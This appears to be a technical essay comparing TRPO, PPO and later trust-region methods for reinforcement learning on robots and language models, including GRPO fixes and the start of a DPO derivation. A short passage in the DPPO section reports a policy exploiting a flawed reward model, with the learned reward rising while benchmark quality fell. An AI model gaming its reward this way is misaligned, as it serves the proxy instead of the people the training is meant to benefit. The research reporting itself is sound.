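The surrogate is wrong because it still uses an 80% chance that the driver takes the slow road at the first junction. At that probability, the fast road would be a good choice at the second junction.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on this error:

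η(new) ≥ *L*(new) − *C* × (largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state)

*C* = 4γ/(1 − γ)² × (largest advantage)

If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals η(old), so a new policy that maximizes the right-hand side can't perform worse than the old one. Kakade and Langford had proved a similar bound, but only for new policies that mix the old policy with another one.

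The difficulty is that *C* is large, at 39,600 times the largest advantage when γ = 0.99. Let α be the largest share of probability that the new policy moves between actions in any state. The surrogate can rise by at most 200α times the largest advantage, while the KL divergence is at least 2α². The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if 200α is greater than 79,200α², so α must be below about 0.0025. If the old policy takes an action 50% of the time, the new policy could take it at most about 50.25% of the time.

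### The retreats from the theorem

Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. They found it hard to pick a smaller coefficient that worked reliably, so they replaced the penalty with a constraint that kept the KL divergence at or below δ. The policies that meet it form the trust region. In their experiments with simulated robots they set δ to 0.01. With γ = 0.99, that is nearly 800 times the largest divergence at which the theorem can guarantee any improvement.

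"Trust Region Policy Optimization" then replaced the largest divergence in any state with the average over the states visited, because constraining every state separately is impractical. The paper called this a heuristic approximation. The two versions performed similarly at balancing a pole on a cart, the only task small enough to test the original constraint. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them from samples.

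TRPO must then maximize the surrogate within the constraint. It uses the same approximations as the natural gradient, so its step also points along *F*⁻¹*g*, where *F* is the policy's Fisher information matrix and *g* is the gradient of the surrogate. To avoid storing *F*, TRPO uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of *F* with vectors. Because the step relies on approximations, TRPO then uses a line search to measure the actual divergence and shorten the step until the divergence is within δ.

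Kakade had already proposed stepping in this direction in 2001, with the natural policy gradient. That method uses a fixed step size, while TRPO adjusts each step's length to stay within the limit on KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues tested whether this difference matters, giving the natural policy gradient the best step size from a coarse search. The natural policy gradient did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to make a simulated robot hop or walk forward. TRPO solved all four. The limit on KL divergence was therefore useful in practice, even though the theorem didn't supply its size.

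Theorists later justified the use of the average, but only weakly. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) both bound how much worse a TRPO update can make the policy. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound in *Constrained Policy Optimization* allows performance to fall by about 1,400 times the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. Kakade and Langford's identity alone limits the fall to 100 times that amount.

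TRPO is only partly principled. It gets its objective and the idea of limiting KL divergence from theory, but its step sizes come from experiments.

### How clipping works

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues wanted a method that was as reliable as TRPO but needed only ordinary gradient descent. They also wanted to take many gradient steps on each batch of data, which often ruins the policy if nothing limits how much it changes.

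PPO works with the importance ratio *r*, which is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. For an action with advantage *A*, the surrogate objective is *rA*. PPO replaces it with

min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

The clip function moves any ratio outside the limits to the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows the objective for a good action (advantage 2) and a bad one (advantage −2).

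| Ratio *r* | Objective when *A* = 2 | Objective when *A* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | −3.0 |

Making the good action more likely improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2, and making the bad action less likely improves it only until the ratio reaches 0.8. PPO takes the minimum so that if the good action has become less likely, or the bad one more likely, the gradient still pushes the ratio back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) found that PPO performed extremely badly without the minimum.

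### Why clipping doesn't confine the policy

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside the limits, but nothing pulls the ratio back. All the actions in a batch share a network, so a step that improves the objective for other actions can push a ratio that is already outside the limits even further out, and so can momentum. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples and found that, depending on the task, the overall gradient pushed clipped ratios further out in 25% to 45% of cases. On almost every task, some ratios rose above 4, although the upper limit was 1.2.

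PPO's clipping does not limit the first step on each batch, because every probability ratio starts at 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. Only the learning rate and the steepness of the objective determine the size of that step.

Even when the ratios stay within the limits, the KL divergence can be large. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the batch contains only the first action. A new policy with probabilities of 0.4, 0.001 and 0.599 has a ratio of exactly 1 for that action. Its KL divergence from the old policy is about 1.5, or 150 times the limit that TRPO used for its simulated robots. Wang and colleagues proved that the divergence can be arbitrarily large in such cases.

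### The original results

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues used seven simulated robot tasks to compare several ways of limiting the policy update. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Limit on the update | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, adjusted during training | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, fixed | 0.72 |
| None | −0.39 |

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" acknowledges that the theory behind TRPO suggests a penalty, so the clipping heuristic had beaten the penalty version, which is closer to the theorem. PPO also outperformed TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the seven tasks. The paper describes the rival implementations as tuned, but PPO's clipping limit had been chosen on the same tasks.

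In a comparison of three algorithms on 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest on 30, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, scored higher than PPO by the end of training on 28. The comparison did not include TRPO. OpenAI said it had made PPO its default algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance".

### What the code contained

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified nine features of OpenAI's PPO code, which they called code-level optimizations, that the 2017 paper barely mentioned or left out. The code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, rescales observations to a standard mean and variance, and cuts off extreme values of both. It starts the network from specially scaled random weights, uses tanh nonlinearities, sometimes lowers the learning rate during training, and limits the length of the gradient.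 It also applies clipping to the value network, whose estimates of each state's value help to compute the advantages.

Most of these additions have nothing to do with PPO's update rule, and TRPO could use them too. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested both PPO and TRPO with and without them. PPO-M is PPO without the additions, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. They tuned each method and trained at least 80 agents for each score. The table also includes PPO-NoClip, which keeps the additions but removes the clipping of the ratio.

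| Method | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| TRPO+ | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO-M | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO-NoClip | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Most people had been comparing PPO with the additions to TRPO without them, and PPO wins that comparison on every task. When both have the additions, PPO's lead on Hopper shrinks from 470 points to 47, and TRPO is well ahead on Humanoid. On Walker2d, adding them to TRPO closes only about half the gap, but PPO without them does slightly worse than TRPO without them. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions account for most of PPO's gain.

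TRPO+ and PPO weren't tuned in exactly the same way. The tuning for TRPO+ tried different combinations of the additions, while PPO used the standard combination from OpenAI's code. TRPO+ also had a schedule for changing its KL limit during training, which PPO can't use. These differences may have helped TRPO+, but they don't affect the comparison between PPO and PPO-M, where the additions made a difference of 17% to 20%.

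The PPO-NoClip result bears more directly on clipping, the reason people gave for PPO's success. PPO-NoClip beat PPO-M on all three tasks and roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid, so clipping isn't necessary for good performance. The 2017 experiment got a score of −0.39 without clipping, but it kept the learning rate fixed when it removed clipping. The best learning rates for PPO-NoClip were about five to eight times lower than those for PPO. A lower learning rate probably limits how far the policy moves, as clipping was meant to do.

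Measurements of the policies support this interpretation. With well-chosen settings, PPO and PPO-M both kept the average KL divergence small, although their largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) points out that *N* steps of gradient ascent with learning rate α and gradient norms of at most *c* can't move the weights by more than *N*α*c*. PPO may therefore stay close to the old policy, as the theory recommends, largely because of settings that are secondary in its description.

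### Mirror descent and a rematch

Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, repeated the comparison while testing an algorithm of their own, MDPO. They derived it from mirror descent, a standard method in convex optimization. At each step, mirror descent improves a straight-line approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. With KL divergence as the penalty, and complete freedom to choose the probabilities, the best new policy is

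new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*t* × advantage)

where *t* is the step size. If two actions each have a probability of 0.5 and their advantages are 1 and −1, a step size of 0.1 raises the better action's probability to 0.55, and a step size of 1 raises it to 0.88. A neural network can't set the probabilities in every state independently, so MDPO approximates the solution by taking ten gradient steps on each batch. A single step wouldn't be enough, because the KL penalty has zero gradient at the old policy, so the first step ignores it just as PPO's first step ignores clipping.

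The table shows average scores over five runs of ten million steps each. All three algorithms used the usual additions and estimated advantages in the same way.

| Task | PPO | TRPO | MDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,051 | 1,979 | 2,361 |
| Walker2d | 1,490 | 4,473 | 4,834 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,041 | 3,751 | 4,172 |
| Ant | 59 | 4,682 | 5,211 |
| Humanoid | 529 | 4,414 | 3,234 |
| Humanoid standing up | 97,223 | 149,847 | 155,261 |

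TRPO beat PPO on every task except Hopper, where the difference was well within the noise. Without the additions, TRPO beat PPO on all six tasks, though only barely on Humanoid.

These gaps are much larger than the ones Engstrom and colleagues found, and some of the difference probably comes from tuning. Tomar and colleagues used the PPO settings from the 2017 paper, which Schulman and colleagues had chosen for runs of one million steps. On Ant, both algorithms reached about 1,000 points after a million steps, and then PPO got worse while TRPO kept improving. The experiment is good evidence that PPO with those settings is unstable in long runs, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned PPO is worse than TRPO.

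MDPO's results suggest that TRPO's theorem may have had the right form of objective but a useless value for its coefficient. MDPO's objective is the surrogate minus a KL penalty, which is roughly the form that the theorem recommends and that performed worse than clipping in 2017. Tomar and colleagues suspect that it works better in MDPO because they use the whole batch for each gradient step and increase the penalty steadily during training. Their coefficient starts at 1, whereas the theorem's is tens of thousands of times the largest advantage.

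More recent results favor PPO. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), TRPO scored below PPO on every robot task, even though it controlled the KL divergence more tightly and its scores varied less between runs. The paper attributes the gap to TRPO updating the policy once per batch, while PPO went through each batch ten times. That is plausible, but the comparison used only three runs per task, and Tomar and colleagues had found that taking several steps per batch didn't help TRPO. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), which trained policies to generate discrete objects such as small molecules, a version of PPO with a bonus for randomness beat TRPO, even when both estimated advantages in the same way.

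Neither algorithm wins consistently once both have the same additions. The ranking changes with the task, the length of training and the settings.

### How much the update rule matters

The additions matter, but so do other parts of the algorithm. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built a program with more than 50 adjustable design choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. They varied related choices together at random because the best value of one often depends on another.

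PPO's clipped objective did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. When each objective was given its best settings, PPO's still led on the two hardest tasks. The plain policy gradient, which doesn't keep the new policy near the old one, was among the worst on all five. But TRPO wasn't one of the alternatives, and all the other settings started from values close to PPO's defaults, which may have favored PPO.

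Some of the details affected performance as much as changing the algorithm. Starting training with smaller weights in the policy's last layer improved performance on Humanoid by 66%, yet Andrychowicz and colleagues note that papers rarely mention this choice. Rescaling the observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Clipping the value network's updates, one of the nine features of OpenAI's code, made performance worse. The additions had evidently accumulated by trial and error.

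### The theorists' reply

By 2022 the usual explanation of PPO, that it approximates TRPO's theorem, had failed. *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) proposed another. It proved that the algorithms in a large class, which includes PPO, never make the policy worse and eventually reach the best possible one.

A mirror learning algorithm chooses the policy with the highest expected advantage minus a penalty, called the drift. The drift can be almost anything that is never negative and that has a value and a gradient of zero at the old policy. The algorithm may also restrict its choice to a neighborhood of the old policy. TRPO has a neighborhood and no drift. PPO has no neighborhood, and its drift is the amount that clipping takes off the objective:

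clipped objective = *rA* − max(0, (*r* − clip(*r*)) × *A*)

With an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, the drift is 0.6, which reduces the objective from 3.0 to 2.4. The drift is zero while the ratio is within the limits, so it meets the conditions.

The proof of improvement for PPO is short. In every state, the new policy maximizes expected advantage minus drift. The old policy's expected advantage and drift are both zero, so the new policy's maximum is at least zero. Since drift is never negative, the new policy's expected advantage must also be at least zero in every state. By Kakade and Langford's identity, its performance therefore can't fall, whichever states it visits.

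This argument assumes that the algorithm has the exact advantages, finds the exact maximum, and can set the probabilities in each state independently. PPO estimates advantages from samples, takes a few dozen or a few hundred gradient steps, and uses a network whose weights affect the probabilities in every state.

Assuming independent choices removes most of the problem that trust regions were meant to solve. Maximizing the surrogate led to a reward of −1 because the driver's policy had the same *p* at both junctions. If the driver could choose separately at each junction, a single update toward the actions with positive advantages would select the fast road and then the slow road, earning the maximum reward of 1 without clipping or a constraint. Schulman and colleagues had made the same point in 2015. They noted that an update never makes the policy worse if its expected advantage is nonnegative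 in every state, but that approximation makes negative values unavoidable in some states.

The theorem also covers the algorithm with no drift and no neighborhood, which picks the action that looks best in each state. Kuba and colleagues describe this approach as unstable with neural networks. Because the guarantee applies equally to PPO and to a method PPO was supposed to improve on, it can't explain why PPO works better.

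They do offer one testable explanation, which is that the adjustable KL penalty in the 2017 paper failed because it jumps between values and so doesn't qualify as a drift. But its best score was 0.74, and the paper's fixed penalty, which does qualify, reached only 0.72. They cite later work in which fixed penalties performed well, so the prediction may hold in other settings. Their own experiments used three toy problems, the largest on a five-by-five grid, with one run of each algorithm, and didn't test PPO's drift.

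*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) analyzes a version of PPO closer to the code. It treats the repeated passes over a batch as gradient steps that become more biased as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, and it proves convergence with this bias included. This derivation also came after the algorithm, but it covers data reuse, which Andrychowicz and colleagues found crucial for learning from limited experience.

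### Why PPO spread

PPO is easier to use than TRPO. The 2017 PPO paper describes the method as a change of a few lines to an ordinary policy gradient program, and it works with standard optimizers such as Adam. TRPO needs conjugate gradients and a line search, which Tomar and colleagues describe as a poor fit for software that computes gradients automatically. According to Schulman and colleagues, TRPO is also incompatible with dropout and with networks that share weights between the policy and the value estimate.

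It is less clear how much computation PPO saves. In 2015 Schulman and colleagues reported that a TRPO update took only slightly more computation than the gradient alone, but their Atari network had 33,500 weights. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls TRPO highly inefficient and hard to apply to large problems. PPO's simpler update has therefore probably become a bigger advantage as networks have grown.

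If only performance mattered, one of PPO's more principled successors might have replaced it. Wang and colleagues changed the clipping rule so that it responds to KL divergence and pulls the policy back, which restores a guarantee of improvement. In their tests, the modified version learned faster than PPO, scored higher, and was still simple to implement. MDPO also beat PPO on all six tasks in its inventors' tests. Yet the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still presents PPO as the important algorithm for games and robotics, and describes it as simpler than TRPO and equally good in practice. PPO's popularity is good evidence that people value convenience, but it gives little reason to think that clipping is better than a constraint.

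PPO is also less convenient than its formula suggests. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), now teaches that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". Coding only the clipped objective produces something like PPO-M, which scored 2% below plain TRPO on Walker2d and 5% to 15% above it on the other two tasks.

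## Has trust-region theory helped reinforcement learning on language models?

Researchers developed TRPO and PPO on simulated robots and video games. Most reinforcement learning on language models now uses methods related to PPO, often to train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Trust-region theory has helped in this work mainly by letting researchers find flaws in existing methods. Researchers have also used the theory to derive new methods. These beat PPO's clipping in their inventors' tests, but their advantage over good heuristics is often small.

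### What changed

A language model chooses among far more actions than a simulated robot's controller or a video game player. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have 151,936 possible tokens at every step (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025, *TROLL*). Nearly all of these tokens are very unlikely at any given step, but together they are sampled often. In one Qwen3 model, tokens with a probability of 1% or less made up 7.8% of those sampled (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*).

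The reward is usually a single score for the whole answer, so every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, including any that are mistakes. Developers don't discount this reward, so the discount factor γ is 1, and the coefficient in TRPO's theorem, which contains 1/(1 − γ)², becomes infinite.

Developers also generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Small numerical differences between the two lead to slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical. If the first program gives a rare token a probability of 0.0001 and the second gives it 0.00013, the importance ratio is 1.3, outside PPO's usual limits, before training has changed the weights.

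Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of TRPO's theorem for this setting. They measure the change in the policy by total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If rewards are between −1 and 1, answers have at most *T* tokens, and *D* is the largest distance at any position, then

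improvement ≥ surrogate gain − 2*T*(*T* − 1)*D*²

The surrogate gain can't exceed 2*TD*, so the theorem can guarantee an improvement only when *D* is below 1/(*T* − 1). When *T* is 16,384, the maximum answer length in tokens in several of the experiments, that limit is about 0.00006. The experiments used a threshold of 0.2, which is over 3,000 times larger.

For long answers they prefer a second bound, which subtracts four times the sum of the distances over the whole answer. But the surrogate gain is at most twice that sum, so this bound can never be positive. It limits how much harm an update can do but doesn't guarantee any improvement. As with TRPO, researchers have to set the size of the limit by experiment.

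### Training without a value network

For a language model, PPO's value network is expensive to train and often inaccurate. It's easier to sample several answers to the same question and compare them. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, calculates each answer's advantage as

(reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean reward of the other answers from each answer's reward and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, while RLOO gives them 1 and −0.33.

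Arash Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that most of PPO's components are unnecessary for RLHF. PPO's designers had to cope with very noisy gradients in networks that started from random weights, whereas RLHF starts from a capable language model that already puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues treated the whole answer as a single action and found that RLOO and plain REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, outperformed PPO. They also found that PPO's clipping rarely took effect.

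This argument doesn't apply to every kind of training. Qi and colleagues collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on them. When they took four gradient steps on each batch of answers without limiting the update, the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities grew until performance collapsed, even though the learning rate was very low.

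### Errors in GRPO's formula

Researchers found two kinds of error in GRPO by comparing its formula with the gradient it was supposed to estimate. Zichen Liu and colleagues corrected the first in 2025 with Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right".

GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty. The model can therefore reduce the penalty on each token by making its wrong answers longer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also distorts training, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. It multiplies the advantages by about 4 when one answer in 16 is correct but only by 2 when half are. Dr. GRPO leaves out both divisions.

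The other error is in the KL penalty. An exact calculation would need the whole vocabulary at every position, so GRPO estimates the divergence from the sampled token as

*x* − ln *x* − 1

where *x* is the reference policy's probability divided by the trained policy's. This estimate is right on average and never negative. But training uses only its gradient, which is wrong on average. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which credits the result to Tang and Munos, explains that the gradient belongs to the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The table shows how strongly each version pushes down the log-probability of a sampled token. A negative number means a push upward.

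| Trained policy's probability ÷ reference policy's | Correct push | GRPO's push |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −99 |

GRPO's penalty is meant to stop the trained policy from favoring tokens that are unlikely under the reference policy, but its push against such a change never exceeds 1, however large the change. When the trained policy instead makes a token much less likely than the reference policy does, the push can be enormous. The diffusion paper found that GRPO's estimator produced sudden spikes in the gradient, while the gradient stayed steady with ½(ln *x*)², an estimator whose average gradient is correct.

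Earlier RLHF methods subtracted the penalty from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that this gives the right gradient on average if the penalty is −ln *x*. Putting −ln *x* directly in the loss has no effect on average, even though its value would look correct on a training chart. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of GRPO's estimator with the gradient of the squared estimator.

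Another fix is to multiply GRPO's estimate by the importance ratio. The estimate's average then equals the true divergence for any new policy, so its gradient is also right. DeepSeek used this fix for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Almost a year later, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported that nearly every GRPO implementation still had the error. It advised putting the penalty in the reward until libraries included the fix. Many training recipes for mathematics leave out the KL penalty, so the error does not affect them.

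### Repairs found by experiment

Other repairs were responses to problems observed in training. Qiying Yu and colleagues noticed that models trained with GRPO soon gave nearly identical answers to each question, which left little to learn from. Their method, DAPO (2025), raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8. It also skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because those answers all have an advantage of zero.

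DAPO also gives every token in a group of answers equal weight, which removes the length bias that Dr. GRPO corrects. The two papers came out in the same month, but DAPO started from training behavior and Dr. GRPO from the GRPO formula.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) is a rare comparison by someone who didn't invent any of the methods. Lian trained the same model with each method on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, then tested each trained version on general reasoning problems. DAPO did best, but only with its rule for skipping questions turned off.

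*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later offered a justification for DAPO's limits. It points out that −ln *r*, where *r* is the importance ratio, is a single-token estimate of KL divergence. Keeping ln *r* between −0.23 and 0.23 keeps *r* between about 0.8 and 1.26, which is close to DAPO's range. But capping the estimate at 0.23 produces only the lower limit. The upper limit requires capping ln *r* at 0.23 as well.

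GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies clipping to whole answers instead of tokens, which seems principled because the reward is for the whole answer. The true importance ratio of an answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a ratio of about 21,000. GSPO instead uses the thousandth root of that product, 1.01, which is much more stable but is not the ratio the theory calls for.

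### The trouble with ratios

Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping is too strict with rare tokens and too lenient with common ones, because it depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, not on how much probability has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, so PPO stops reinforcing the token, although only 0.001 of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.73, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows the change, although 170 times as much probability has moved.

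Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, reached the same diagnosis from the approximation that underlies the natural gradient, in which KL divergence grows with

½ × old probability × (*r* − 1)²

At a ratio of 1.2, this is 0.016 for a token with probability 0.8 and 0.0002 for one with probability 0.01. PPO treats both tokens as having reached the limit.

Both groups also acknowledge that earlier researchers had noticed the symptoms. Responses included DAPO's higher limit and CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax that caps the ratio but keeps the gradient of every token.

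### Limits derived from a divergence

Qi and colleagues proposed DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), which stops an update when the distance between the old and new policies is too large. Measuring this distance exactly would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on KL divergence. It calculates the highest and lowest probability a token could have under any policy within that limit, and uses these as its clipping bounds. This requires solving an equation for each token, though a lookup table could save that work during training. RIPO, the method in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, allows the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to differ from 1 by up to √(δ/old probability).

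The table shows where each method stops pushing a rare token up and a common token down, using settings from the experiments.

| Method | Limit for a token starting at 0.01 | Limit for a token starting at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (0.8 to 1.2) | 0.012 | 0.72 |
| DAPO (0.8 to 1.28) | 0.013 | 0.72 |
| DPPO (distance of 0.2) | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| BandPO (KL of 0.05) | 0.078 | 0.78 |
| RIPO (δ = 0.05) | 0.032 | 0.69 |

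TROLL limits changes to the whole token distribution instead of one token's probability. When the new policy's KL divergence from the old one is too large at some position, TROLL replaces the new distribution with the closest one inside the limit, which is a weighted geometric average of the old and new distributions. For example, if the old policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the new one gives them 0.2 and 0.8, equal weights produce 0.5 and 0.5. Five to ten tokens usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability, so TROLL can ignore the rest. Unlike clipping, it keeps the gradient when a change exceeds the limit.

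Becker and colleagues report that replacing clipping with TROLL raised success rates by 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming. They tested it with several model families and ways of estimating advantages. TROLL also trained some models on which clipping failed completely.

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with CISPO and with a version of GRPO that uses DAPO's wider clipping range. In five large experiments on mathematics problems, with Qwen3 models of up to 30 billion weights, DPPO learned faster than this version of GRPO and ended with higher scores. Training collapsed in one experiment with GRPO and in another with CISPO.

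They also tried DPPO on RLHF. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 59% before training, 77% after GRPO and 81% after DPPO. These scores come from step 150 because AlpacaEval results later got worse while the learned reward kept rising. Limiting each update evidently doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a flawed reward model over many updates.

BandPO and RIPO have more detailed results. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics competitions, in percent. For BandPO, the other baseline is GRPO with DAPO's limits. For RIPO, it is the best of DAPO, GSPO and two other variants of GRPO.

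| Experiment | GRPO | Best other baseline | Derived method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BandPO, Qwen 1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| BandPO, Qwen 3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| BandPO, Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| BandPO, Llama 8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| RIPO, Qwen 1.7B | 11.2 | 14.8 | 15.4 |
| RIPO, Llama 3B | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| RIPO, Qwen 4B | 25.7 | 28.4 | 30.1 |
| RIPO, Qwen 8B | 28.5 | 35.3 | 38.5 |

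The derived methods won every comparison, but in most rows the other baseline achieved at least half of their gain over GRPO. Tuning could explain some of the remaining gain. On the 3B model, Li and colleagues tried three sizes of trust region for BandPO but only the default setting for DAPO's limits. BandPO's two lower-scoring settings got 20.4 and 20.3, slightly below the 20.5 for DAPO's limits. On the 7B model, however, all three BandPO settings beat DAPO's limits.

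### Does the diagnosis explain the gains?

There is good evidence that clipping restricts rare tokens too much. When Qi and colleagues switched off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and changed nothing else in GRPO, training became much more efficient. The tokens that clipping had blocked most often included numbers, mathematical symbols, and words such as "Wait" and "Since" that help structure an argument.

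The idea behind DAPO also needed revising after this experiment. Removing both the upper and lower limits for rare tokens worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's answers varied but hardly sped up learning, while removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but performance later fell.

There is less evidence that being too lenient with common tokens matters. PPO stops a token's probability from falling by more than 20% of its old value, so it can never fall by more than 0.2. DPPO with a threshold of 0.2 therefore allows every fall that PPO allows, including the one from 0.90 to 0.73. RIPO's default limits are also wider than PPO's for every token. Both methods beat GRPO, so their success can't depend on tighter limits on common tokens.

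Tighter limits on common tokens may still help a little. BandPO restricts these tokens more than PPO does, and when Li and colleagues loosened those limits to match DAPO's, average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

Yao and colleagues, four of whom had worked on DPPO, tested how closely a method needs to follow the theory. Their method, DRPO, replaces DPPO's abrupt cutoff with a smooth penalty that pulls the policy back once it has gone too far. It matched or beat the other methods in all six settings. But its penalty is weighted by the size of the advantage, so it isn't a true divergence. Removing that weighting made training unstable, and ordinary penalties based on KL divergence or total variation did worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that the gradient a penalty produces matters more than which divergence it nominally measures.

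They also found that training with no trust region sometimes did very well, although its performance dropped in three of the six settings. In one, accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

The theory has helped most clearly in choosing which policy to measure the distance from. The theorem uses the distance from the policy that generated the data, but open-source code commonly recomputes the old probabilities with the trainer and measures from those. In Qi and colleagues' test on solvable problems, a method that did this collapsed. DPPO was stable in the same test, but it also collapsed when they changed only this and used the recomputed probabilities. Measuring from the sampler's probabilities, as the theorem requires, also saves about a quarter of the training compute because it skips the recomputation.

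Theory has therefore helped more with diagnosing methods than with inventing them. It explained a problem practitioners had already noticed, revealed errors in GRPO that they had missed, and narrowed the search for replacements. Researchers still needed experiments to choose among the replacements and set their limits.

### Comparisons and adoption

It isn't clear which derived method is best, because they have mostly been compared with heuristics rather than with each other. The tests of RIPO, for example, didn't include DPPO, TROLL or BandPO.

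Mao, Zhou and colleagues, one of whom had worked on DPPO, derived a refinement of it in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A change early in an answer affects everything after it, so the error it can cause grows with the number of tokens still to come. Their method sets stricter limits on early tokens and tightens the limits further as changes accumulate. It had the best average scores in their tests.

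There is little public evidence on which methods leading open models use, and it doesn't favor any single method. According to Yao and colleagues, Moonshot used online policy mirror descent for Kimi K2.5 in 2026, so at least one leading model relies on the family of derived methods that includes MDPO. MiniMax used its own method, CISPO, for its M1 model in 2025.

GRPO also remains in wide use, but its name doesn't fully specify a method. *What Broke & Why* reports that the same GRPO recipe gives different results in three open-source libraries because they average the loss differently by default.

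## Is DPO equivalent to the reinforcement learning it was derived from?

DPO (direct preference optimization) is an attempt to get the same result as reinforcement learning on language models without the large amount of compute it takes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived a simple loss on pairs of answers in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and argued that it has the same solution as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their algebra is correct, but the two solutions match only if the preference data are enough to determine how good every possible answer is, and real data never are. In most studies that have since compared the two methods, reinforcement learning has produced better models than DPO but used more compute.

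### From a reward to a loss

For each question, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes the average, over answers *y* drawn from π, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ref(y))

where r is the reward, ref(y) is the reference policy's probability of the answer, and the second term is the KL penalty. Now define another policy,

π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

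β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

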